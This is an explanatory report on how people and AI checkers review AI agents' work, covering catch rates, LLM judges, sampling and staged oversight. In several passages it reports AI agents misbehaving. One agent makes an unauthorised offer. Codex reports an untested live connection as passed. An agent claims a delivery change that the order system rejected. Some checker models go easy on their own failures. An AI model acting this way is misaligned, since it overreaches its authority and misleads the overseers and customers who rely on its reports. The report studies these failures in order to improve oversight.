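Review worked much better in an older system. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, 2018) followed 217 medical notes that physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcription of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

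The software's drafts contained 468 clinically significant errors, the transcriptionists' versions 41, and the signed notes 21. The transcriptionists reduced the number of these errors by about 91%, and the physicians reduced the number that remained by about half. The share of notes with at least one such error fell from 63.6% to 14.7% and then to 7.8%.

Transcriptionists correct text for a living, and they normally have the recording to compare it with. Many of the software's mistakes were also conspicuous. It turned "lamotrigine therapy", a drug treatment, into "layman will try therapy". AI agents in 2026 rarely write such nonsense, and their errors tend to read well. The packaging supplier therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to remove 91% of the errors. But it can give the reviewers an equivalent of the recording by showing the order, the customer's notes and the record of approvals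 beside each draft.

The physicians saw only the errors that a professional had already missed, so their lower rate does not show that they were worse at reviewing. When two of the researchers independently marked the errors in a sample of 33 notes, each missed about 22% of those the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were small changes to ordinary words.

### Omissions

Some of the hardest errors to see in these notes were missing words. One physician prescribed the opioid painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The instruction in the patient's record looks complete, but it means taking the drug every four hours whether or not it is needed.

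Across all the notes, omissions survived slightly more often than additions. The signed notes contained 4.7% as many missing words or phrases as the software's drafts, and 3.7% as many added ones. The gap is small perhaps because a transcriptionist can hear missing words in the recording, which a person who has only the draft can't do.

Omissions are also common in newer AI-written notes. According to the studies reviewed in *For the record*, AI systems left out material from 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts of appointments and invented material in 1.47% of the sentences in their notes. Omissions made up most of the errors, but invented sentences were more dangerous on average. If left uncorrected, 44% of invented sentences could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions.

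### Visible failure signals

Researchers have tried several ways to raise the catch rate, but none has strong evidence behind it yet. One is to make failures visible. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily identified visible defects, but they also had to make the automatic check pass before they could move on. Comparing visible with silent defects therefore does not fairly measure how much a warning helps.

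The experiment gives better evidence on whether one failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit people becoming more careful after a failure and relaxing after a single success, but the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% after.

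A company should therefore attach warnings to particular errors, such as a price in an email to the buyer who wants a phone call, instead of hoping that occasional failures will keep people alert. Someone would still need to read the messages that trigger no warning. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that after running two sets of tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

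### Stated assumptions

Another approach is to have the agent's display show what the task required and what the agent assumed. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of requirements, each marked as met or unmet, with the agent's assumptions below. For example, the agent might have assumed that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

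| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the list, but they also took longest with it. Each display had its own questions, so the questions for the list may have been easier.

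The third study, a fairer test, combined the list with the agent's full log and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference in accuracy arose because they rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

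When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, although with so few people this difference could be chance. Their confidence was also higher with the new display, most of all when they were mistaken. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

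This may be partly because the researchers built the list by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, which would have reassured reviewers about a mistake they were supposed to find.

Reviewers still benefit from seeing an agent's assumptions. If the packaging supplier's agent wrote "I assumed this buyer accepts price changes by email", the account manager would spot the problem at once. A tick beside "customer's rules followed" would help much less if the agent had set it. The supplier could instead have software set the tick from the customer database and the recipient list.

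### Planted test errors

A company can also plant errors in the work its reviewers check, as all the experiments with managers and programmers did, and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues tested something similar by showing participants, after the first three tasks, how their solutions had turned out. Participants then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks addressed a relevant risk, and they interpreted the evidence better, though they did not check more often. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap".

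This is the largest improvement in any of the three experiments, but the feedback may not have caused it. Every participant received the feedback, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from practice. Participants' average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so they did not learn from the feedback to recognise when they had missed something.

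Planted errors are useful even if they don't make anyone more careful, because they let the supplier estimate a catch rate it could not otherwise measure. Suppose it plants 30 errors over a few months and a reviewer finds 18. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. A sample of this size can reveal a serious problem, but it is far too small to rank two reviewers whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

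The planted errors should resemble the ones that worry the company. Planting thirty misspellings would not show whether the reviewer catches price announcements addressed to the wrong buyer. The mail system also has to hold back every test draft, even those the reviewer approves. Reviewers who expect planted errors may begin to see faults in sound drafts, so the supplier should count false alarms too.

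### Forming a judgement first

Finally, a reviewer can decide what a good reply needs before reading the draft. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before or while they receive a machine's advice. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 and 2025 in which such designs reduced overreliance on AI in decision-making. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding them to displays like theirs. Neither team tested the idea, and the experiments' results may not apply to checking a letter, which is a different task from deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

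The reasoning is still sound, particularly for omissions. If the reviewer lists what the reply needs, they can compare the draft with the list to see what is missing.

The method fails if the reviewer doesn't know the rule or doesn't open the notes. It also takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the supplier might use it only for complaints and price changes and let reviewers read routine delivery notices as usual.

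## Can another AI do the checking?

If reviewers miss about half of the errors, a company may want a second AI system to check every draft. This AI checker, which researchers call an LLM judge, could read all 200 of the packaging supplier's weekly drafts in a few minutes.

Companies use AI checkers to test a draft against explicit rules, to judge whether the work is good overall, and to pick out what a person should look at. A model that is good at one of these jobs may be poor at another, so the supplier needs evidence about the job it plans to use the model for.

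### Testing a draft against explicit rules

In this job, the checker receives a draft and a list of rules, and decides for each rule whether the draft follows it. Adobe sells such a system for websites and marketing material. A company uploads its brand guidelines, and software called the Governance Agent turns their requirements into separate checks, according to Adobe's *How to Import a Brand Policy*. The *Governance Agent Overview* says it covers tone, claims, logos, typography and imagery, among other things. A feature described in *Preflight* runs the checks before a page goes live and grades any problems by severity. *Validate brand compliance* describes a tool that lets the user open the passage of the guidelines behind each issue, then approve, edit or reject the suggestion.

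These pages describe what Adobe intends its products to do but give no accuracy figures. Adobe warns users to double-check the responses because they may be inaccurate or misleading.

Converting guidelines into checks can also lose part of their meaning. If the software reduced the packaging supplier's dry tone to a ban on exclamation marks, a gushing email could still pass. Somebody who knows the company's voice should read the checks before anyone relies on them.

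CoworkerBench, the set of simulated workdays, better measures how accurately a model can apply explicit rules. The model that applied the benchmark's written checks agreed with human reviewers on about 93% of rulings, but this figure overstates how well it found errors. Agents passed most checks, so a model that approved everything would have agreed with the reviewers about 86% of the time.

The catch rate is more informative. Reviewers ruled 234 times that the agent had failed a check, and the model caught about 70% of these failures, passing the other 29.5%. It failed only 3.3% of the checks that reviewers passed. The reviewers weren't always right, since two reviewers judging the same check disagreed about one time in ten. The model and the reviewers agreed less often on checks about keeping confidences (82%, against 94% on the rest), but so did pairs of human reviewers.

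### Judging overall quality

Supervisors may prefer to ask an AI checker whether an email is good, because that saves them from writing checks. Barres and colleagues tested this approach on 446 of their simulated workdays. The benchmark's own judge had passed 214 of these and failed 232. Five models read each workday three times. They saw everything the agent could see that morning, along with its actions and the results, but not the checks. They then judged only whether the agent had handled the workday well.

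| AI checker | Failed workdays it rejected | Passed workdays it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 69% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 30% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22% | 3% |

Four of the five models missed most of the failed workdays. GPT-6.2 Astra caught more, but it also rejected many workdays that had passed. At the same rates, it would stop 14 of the packaging supplier's 20 faulty drafts and 54 of its 180 sound ones. Claude Fable 5.2 would stop only 4 faulty drafts and 5 sound ones. A simulated workday is longer and harder than an email, so these numbers are only illustrative. But Fable 5.2 was the second-best model at doing the workdays and the worst at spotting failed ones, so the supplier shouldn't choose a checker by how well it writes.

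The models rejected 82% of workdays with four or more failed checks but only 32% of those with one failed check, which made up most of the failed workdays.

Barres and colleagues also used a language model to compare the checkers' reasons with the failed checks they had let through. On checks that every quality-control reviewer had rated fair, the checkers did not mention the failure in 47% of cases. In 39%, they described what the agent had done and approved of it. In the remaining 14%, they named the problem but excused it.

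The advertiser's replacement slot is an example of approval. The five models read the two failed workdays 30 times in total and accepted them every time. In 19 of their reasons, they described and endorsed the unauthorised offer. The advertiser's contract, which was in the files, required the sales manager's agreement, but Fable 5.2 explained that "the slot is hers to schedule", a natural assumption about a programming director.

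The remedy depends on what the checker gets wrong. If it overlooks things, a list of rules would draw its attention to them. If it approves unauthorised offers, the company has to specify who may make them. If it tends to excuse problems it has noticed, the company can make any breach of certain rules an automatic failure, as contact centres do with critical errors.

Explicit checks seem to make a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra agreed with the benchmark's judge on 178 of 180 verdicts when it had them, and on 70% of its readings when it didn't. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests used different workdays and presented them differently. Even so, the packaging supplier would do better to ask "Does this email mention a new price, and has the account manager phoned this buyer?" than "Is this a good email?"

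### Choosing what a person should look at

An AI checker could instead leave the verdict to a person and point out which of an agent's decisions deserve attention. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built three tests of this ability, each with 100 software examples.

One test removed requirements from a project's documentation, and the model had to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specified. Another used projects with five hidden changes each, which contradicted the documentation but passed the existing software tests. The last used logs of real sessions with coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model had to identify the decision the user objected to, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

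Sun and colleagues compared giving models the raw material with organising it first, using a method they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For session logs, ordinary software groups each request with the agent's actions and reply, and links related activities. The AI model then reads this record and makes the judgement.

The method usually helped, but the models still often failed to cite relevant evidence. The eight models cited a relevant piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions with the raw logs and 37% to 61% with organised logs, and all eight improved. They did worse on long logs, and the three models tested for this on the raw logs averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third.

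Every session in that test contained a decision worth checking, so a model could not raise a false alarm about a harmless session. The researchers therefore ran another test with 50 sessions that needed a person's attention and 50 that did not. The table shows the results with organised logs and what the same rates would mean for the packaging supplier's 20 faulty and 180 sound drafts.

| Model | Sessions needing attention that it flagged | Other sessions it flagged | Supplier's drafts flagged | Faulty drafts not flagged |
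|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 170 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 66 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 40 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Luna missed little because it flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 would reduce the pile from 200 drafts to 40, but if the reviewer read only those, about 9 faulty emails would go out unread. The reviewer would also miss some of the errors in the flagged drafts:

errors released = errors present × (1 − share flagged × reviewer's catch rate)

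With a catch rate of 60%, 20 × (1 − 0.54 × 0.6), or about 13.5, faulty emails would be sent each week. A reviewer with the same catch rate who read everything would let 8 through. Reading only 40 drafts leaves more time for each, so the catch rate might rise, but even a perfect reviewer could not correct the 9 faulty drafts they never saw. These models are weaker than the best available in late 2026, and decisions in a coding session are quite different from mistakes in an email.

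The approach looks more promising for checking an agent's claims about its own actions. Sun and colleagues added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five tasks once with the method and once without it. In one task, Codex without the method reported that a test of a live connection had passed, although the software had only returned a stored response. With the method, Codex traced where the response came from and reported that nobody had tested the live connection. The supplier's agent makes a similar mistake when it tells a customer that it has changed a delivery point, although the order system has rejected the change. The researchers chose the five tasks because each contained a known kind of problem, so the results don't show how often the method would interrupt good work.

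### AI code review in practice

Software companies already use AI checkers on a large scale. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. But developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI.

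Part of the explanation may be that AI comments also need review, and 89% of respondents said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Only a quarter used AI to decide which parts of a code change to look at first. In the interviews, developers complained that AI lacked knowledge held within teams, especially about old or very large codebases. The survey measured opinions rather than errors caught, so it can't show whether the reviews improved.

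Developers seem to find many AI comments useful. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers on public software projects. Developers marked between 55% and 73% of them as resolved, depending on the tool, although this doesn't prove that they changed the code. The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The AI reviewer was wrong in 67 of these. The developer had written the code that way on purpose in 112, including 64 where the reason was specific to the project and the AI couldn't see it. An AI checker that hasn't seen the supplier's customer notes could similarly object to a plant manager's address on a delivery notice.

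People also tend to comment on different things than AI reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers more often asked what the code was meant to do and pointed to examples elsewhere in the project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of instruction files for coding agents. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of AI comments and 2.8% of human ones, while missing content accounted for 5.4% of AI comments and 24.6% of human ones. In 109 of the 139 cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed.

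In the same study, three AI reviewers were given the changes that people had reviewed, and they reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 human concerns. Any other valid concerns they raised didn't count, so these figures don't measure the share of all problems they caught. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on an AI checker to notice that the supplier's guidance lacks a rule.

A checker's comments can be more useful than its verdict. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on plausible but faulty code, Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes at one setting, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. If the supplier releases every draft that its checker approves, some may contain errors the checker has already described.

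### When two checkers miss the same errors

Using two checkers sounds like a simple way to catch more. How much it helps depends on whether they miss the same errors:

errors released = errors present × share the first misses × share of those the second also misses

Suppose 20 drafts contain one error each, and two checkers each catch 60% of the errors. If their misses are independent, 20 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2 errors remain on average. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20 × 0.4 × 1 = 8 remain, the same number as with one checker.

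Two checkers' misses are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors are visible in the text and the other 10 are breaches of account-specific rules. Two checkers that see only the text might each find all the visible errors and 2 of the breaches, a catch rate of 60%. Even if chance alone determines which breaches each one finds, an average of 6.4 errors (10 × 0.8 × 0.8) would remain, twice the 3.2 expected if misses were independent.

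Now suppose the second checker also has the customers' notes. It finds 9 of the breaches but, because it concentrates on the rules, only 3 of the visible errors. Its catch rate is still 60%, but together the two checkers miss 10 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.8 errors. The supplier gains more by giving the second checker different evidence than by having it read the same text again.

Using a different model may help too. In Barres and colleagues' test without explicit checks, three of the five models were more lenient on their own workdays. Compared with the other checkers, they caught 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of their own failures than of other models' failures. The other two showed no clear bias. But a different model may still miss many of the same problems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of research papers, found that the issues AI systems raised were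 more similar to each other than to those people raised.

A reviewer who sees the checker's "no problems found" before reading the draft may miss errors the checker missed. For complaints and price changes, the supplier could hide the checker's result until the reviewer has decided.

### What to delegate

An AI checker is most useful when the rules are written down and it has access to the records needed to apply them. Ordinary software can handle the simplest cases, such as a missing recipient. The person who knows the account has to apply the unwritten rules and decide cases that the written ones don't settle.

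| Error | Delegate to software or an AI checker | Leave to someone who knows the account |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tone | Banned phrases, excessive length, repeated apologies | Whether the reply suits a customer of ten years |
| Breach of an account-specific rule | Written rules for this customer | Unwritten preferences, and rules that may be out of date |
| Unauthorised offer or promise | Whether an approval is on record | Whether this customer deserves an exception |
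| Disclosure | Other customers' names, internal scores | Hints from which this reader could infer a secret |
| Wrong recipient or timing | Required and forbidden recipients, an open complaint | Whether a message would embarrass the buyer or arrive at a bad moment |
| False statement | Whether the order system shows the change | Which record to believe when two conflict |

The checker also needs a way to avoid guessing. In CoworkerBench, the model could mark a check as passed, failed or undecidable. It had to quote its evidence, and software confirmed that each quotation existed. The supplier could do the same with price changes. If the checker can quote a call log entry showing that the account manager has phoned the buyer, the draft passes that check. If it can't find the log, it should send the draft to the account manager, who will know whether they made the call.

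## How much work should people review?

Companies that use AI disagree about how much of its work people should check. *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 518 American executives at companies with a written AI policy. At 26% of the companies, people approve every AI action they can feasibly review, and at 29% they approve most actions. At 30% they step in only for high-stakes actions, and the other 15% let AI run without approval. The sponsor, Zapier, sells automation software with an approval feature, so it benefits when companies automate more and add a few checkpoints.

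An organisation can have people approve everything the agent does, review only the riskier work, check a sample, or let the agent run and step in when something meets a stated condition. The right choice depends largely on how much time and money a review takes and how much harm it prevents.

### What review costs

In a January 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI in their daily work, nearly half said that correcting AI output takes about as long as doing the task themselves, and 11% said it takes longer, according to the trade publication HR Dive. These answers cover only output that needed correcting. The survey's sponsor, Connext Global, supplies outsourced staff and stands to gain if companies decide that AI needs human oversight. HR Dive also cites an estimate by Workday, which sells HR and finance software, that companies lose almost 40% of their apparent productivity gains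 from AI to rework and poor output.

Senior staff seem to do more of the work of correcting colleagues' AI-assisted output. Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,078 American workers. Among managers, 57% had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of staff who manage nobody. Among vice-presidents and top executives, it was 63%. This may be partly because managers read more of other people's work and so find more to fix. Founder Reports earns affiliate fees from Amazon, so it benefits from attracting readers, but it has no obvious stake in this result.

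These surveys collected people's impressions rather than timing their work. The impressions are plausible, because the hospital studies that timed clinicians mostly found that AI drafts saved little or no time.

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington draw on a panel discussion with people from industry to describe the reviewer's experience. Someone with little knowledge of a subject can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours checking and rewriting. Tate and Yang estimate that a document's author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have reversed. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

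Review can become most of the work without taking the reviewer any longer. Suppose a report used to take 40 hours to write and 10 to review. If an agent writes it in half an hour and the review still takes 10 hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 95%, while the total falls from 50 hours to 10.5. Reviewers can fall behind when people produce more reports because they are so quick to write. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can check four reports, but a colleague with an agent could generate 80 in that time. Software teams have a similar problem with code, and the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up.

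BCG therefore advises companies to include review time in the business case for an AI system before they buy it. BCG sells advice on such projects, but the suggestion is sensible. If the packaging supplier's reviewer spends six minutes on each of the week's 200 drafts, review takes 20 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $800 a week, or $4 a draft.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents a loss only if the draft contains an error and the reviewer catches it. On average, the review is therefore worth its cost when

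chance of error × catch rate × loss per error > cost of review

Suppose a faulty email costs the supplier an average of $200 in apologies, credits and lost orders. If 10% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, a review prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.6 × $200 = $12, three times its $4 cost. If only 2% of drafts contain an error, a review prevents an average loss of $2.40, which is less than it costs. The supplier breaks even at an error rate of about 3.3%, or $4 ÷ (0.6 × $200).

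The size of the loss matters as much as the error rate. If a particular mistake would cost the supplier a customer worth $5,000, reviewing a draft with a 2% chance of that mistake prevents an average loss of $60. The supplier should give even more weight to a loss it could not survive, because the formula uses averages and a bankrupt company can't make up the loss on later work.

Harmful edits can outweigh the benefit of review. If the reviewer spoils 3 of every 180 sound drafts, as in the earlier example, the damage averages about $3 per draft. At a 10% error rate, review still prevents $9 more damage per draft than it causes. At a 2% error rate, it causes more damage than it prevents, even before counting the reviewer's pay.

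The supplier can measure the cost of a review by timing it and estimate the catch rate by planting errors. The chance of error and the loss are harder to estimate, and a sales manager who has never lost a customer over an email may guess too low. Even rough figures are useful, because the answer often stays the same even if one of them is off by half.

### Approving everything

The best argument for requiring approval of every draft is that nobody has to predict which ones are dangerous. In CoworkerBench, the set of simulated workdays, the unauthorised offer of a replacement slot appeared in a polite answer to a routine question, which a company could easily have classed as low risk. Reviewing emails before they go out also matters because they cannot be unsent. Full review suits a new agent in particular, because the supplier does not yet know what kinds of mistakes it makes or how often.

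The main objection is that approval becomes a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. BCG also notes that companies usually buy AI to save time, so a manager with an efficiency target has a reason to discourage thorough review.

If the supplier's agent starts drafting 600 emails a week and the reviewer still has 20 hours, each draft gets two minutes. Suppose the reviewer then catches only 20% of the faulty drafts, down from 60%, while the share of drafts with errors stays at 10%. The supplier would send 48 faulty emails a week instead of 8. A person will have approved every one of them, so the supplier may feel safer than it did before it had a reviewer.

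Zapier's survey offers weak support for this objection. Among executives whose companies had suffered problems with unsupervised AI, 49% thought their workplace now had too much oversight, compared with 9% at other companies. Gillespie suggests that reviewers may be approving work they have no time to check, or that companies that watch AI closely are the ones that notice its failures. Companies may also have added checks after something went wrong, and their executives may find them tiresome. Gillespie also asserts that companies approving every feasible action get no better output than those reviewing only high-stakes work, but the survey did not measure output quality.

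### Reviewing by risk

A company that reviews only its riskier work can spend longer on each piece. Suppose 40 of the supplier's 200 drafts are quotations, price changes and replies to complaints, and these contain 16 of the week's 20 errors. The other 160 are delivery notices and contain 4. By the cost rule, reviewing a riskier draft prevents an average loss of $48, while reviewing a delivery notice prevents an average loss of $3, which is less than the review costs.

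The table compares some ways of using the reviewer's time before release. The assumptions are that a six-minute review catches 60% of errors and that a 15-minute review with the customer's notes and the order system open catches 90%.

| Drafts reviewed | Reviewer's time | Errors caught | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, 6 minutes each | 20 hours | 12 | 8 |
| 40 riskier drafts, 6 minutes each | 4 hours | 9.6 | 10.4 |
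| 40 riskier drafts, 15 minutes each | 10 hours | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| 50 chosen at random, 6 minutes each | 5 hours | 3 | 17 |

With these numbers, carefully reviewing 40 drafts lets fewer errors through than quickly reviewing all 200, and takes half the time. This result depends on the assumption that the careful review catches 90% of errors. If it caught only 70%, 8.8 errors would get through, slightly more than with the quick review, though the supplier would still save 10 hours.

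It also depends on sorting the drafts well. In Zapier's survey, 66% of companies based their approval policies on regulatory requirements, 52% on whether someone can undo the action and 49% on its dollar value or business impact. These criteria wouldn't help the packaging supplier much. Few regulations cover its emails, nobody can undo them, and a delivery notice has no obvious dollar value. The supplier would do better to sort by content and customer. A delivery notice to the customer whose plant manager must receive a copy is riskier than one to a customer with no special rules, even if the wording is identical.

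Software can do much of this sorting using the customer database. An AI checker can also select drafts, but those tested so far either flag nearly everything or miss many of the drafts that need attention. Whatever does the sorting, someone should regularly read a few of the drafts marked safe, because otherwise the supplier would never learn that it had misclassified a dangerous kind of email.

### Sampling

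Random sampling lets reviewers estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, with a small fraction of the effort of reading everything. It is a poor way to stop errors, as the last row of the table shows. For delivery notices that aren't worth reviewing one by one, a monthly sample can show whether that is still true.

A small sample can easily miss a low error rate. If a share p of all drafts contain an error, and the supplier draws n of them at random from a long run of work, the sample contains at least one error with probability

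1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent makes errors in 2% of its email drafts, a sample of 50 has a 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, chance of containing at least one error. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, each draft has a 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% chance of containing an error that the reviewer finds, so the chance of finding at least one in the sample is 1 − 0.988^50, or 45%. The other 55% of the time, the supplier would see a report with no errors.

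A larger sample can support a stronger conclusion. If the true error rate were 2%, a sample of 150 drafts would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.98^150). Finding 150 drafts that are truly free of errors therefore suggests that the rate is below about 2%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this estimate: if n cases contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n.

A reviewer who finds no errors may have missed some. If a reviewer catches 60% of faulty drafts, finding none in 150 shows only that the error rate is probably below 3.3% (2% ÷ 0.6), rather than the 2% that would apply if the reviewer caught them all. To show that the rate is probably below 2%, the supplier would need about 250 drafts in which the reviewer finds no errors. The same correction applies when the reviewer does find errors. If the same reviewer finds 3 faulty drafts in 50, the best estimate is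 that there were 5, an error rate of 10% rather than 6%.

An average can also hide a customer for whom the agent is nearly always wrong. Suppose one customer receives 2 of the supplier's 200 weekly emails, and the agent breaks that customer's rule both times. These breaches add only one percentage point to the supplier's overall error rate. A reviewer who reads 50 of each week's drafts at random will see neither email in 56% of weeks, and will miss the breach in the other weeks too if they don't know the rule.

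To fix this, the supplier could sample by account, reading at least one email to every customer each month and more for customers with unusual rules. This over-represents small customers, so the supplier should weight each customer group's error rate by that group's share of all emails when calculating the overall rate.

### Monitoring with escalation

Sampling finished emails won't reveal what an agent did while preparing them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with checking outputs alone. An agent works through many steps, so a mistake in one can carry over to later ones. Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, because they build agents to choose their own. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to supervise an agent while it works.

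They also recognise that this is hard, because an agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Passi had already helped interview developers who rarely watched their agents live. The paper therefore recommends ways to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it, such as grouping related actions so a reviewer can judge them together.

How much people need to review depends on what the agent can change. If a supplier's agent can only write drafts, a reviewer who sees the draft and the relevant records has nearly all the information they need. If the agent can also change the price table, the supplier needs an alert when that table changes.

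Conditions for escalation can be specific. In a Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Legion renews prescriptions for drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. In a similar pilot by the company Doctronic, which covers many kinds of common drugs, patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any time, according to the department's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The packaging supplier could similarly hold the agent's next reply whenever a customer asks to speak to someone.

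Escalation takes very little of people's time when nothing goes wrong, and it brings in an expert for the cases that need one. But it works only for conditions that somebody thought of beforehand. An email that breaks an unwritten rule won't trigger an alert, so the supplier would still have to check a sample of the emails that weren't stopped.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

More troublingly, Mitchell and colleagues claim that in all four approaches "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on what she called the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the person in charge of it gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so they are least prepared for the rare and difficult cases when the machine fails. An account manager who hasn't written to a buyer for a year may no longer remember why the buyer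 wants a phone call.

Staffing decisions could make this worse. Tate and Yang report burnout and high turnover among expert reviewers, while companies dismiss junior staff or stop hiring them. When an expert resigns, a less experienced colleague who trusts AI more may take over and approve its work faster. It is also unclear where the next generation of experts will learn the job.

The evidence that reviewing damages skill is still limited. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research, some of it about activities other than reviewing. One study, for example, measured brain activity in people who used AI to write essays. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration. None of this shows how quickly someone who reviews business emails would lose skill, or whether a few weeks of ordinary work would restore it.

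Mitchell and colleagues dispute that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is harder than using a search engine, but a weaker reason to think that people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues also caution against relying on better displays, pointing out that an explanation can be wrong and that no display will stop a reviewer from being tired.

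Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. The supplier's account managers could write 10 of the week's 200 emails themselves. If each took 10 minutes longer than reviewing a draft, this would add less than two hours of work a week. It would also show how often people make the same mistakes as the agent.

A company can also look for signs of fatigue, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to score well. For example, a reviewer who knows that the supplier tracks review time can leave a draft open without reading it.

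### Staged loosening in Utah

An organisation can start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments for the skin and does not handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla temporary relief from some state rules, without the state's endorsement, and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system.

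Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives Nolla's description of the stages:

| Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

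ASCO AI in Oncology describes more frequent checks, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third. Nolla can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

This order is sensible because the company reviews everything while it knows least about the AI's performance on real patients, and keeps reading every case for a while after it stops approving them beforehand. Even in the last stage, the physicians review a random sample and every case that has shown signs of trouble.

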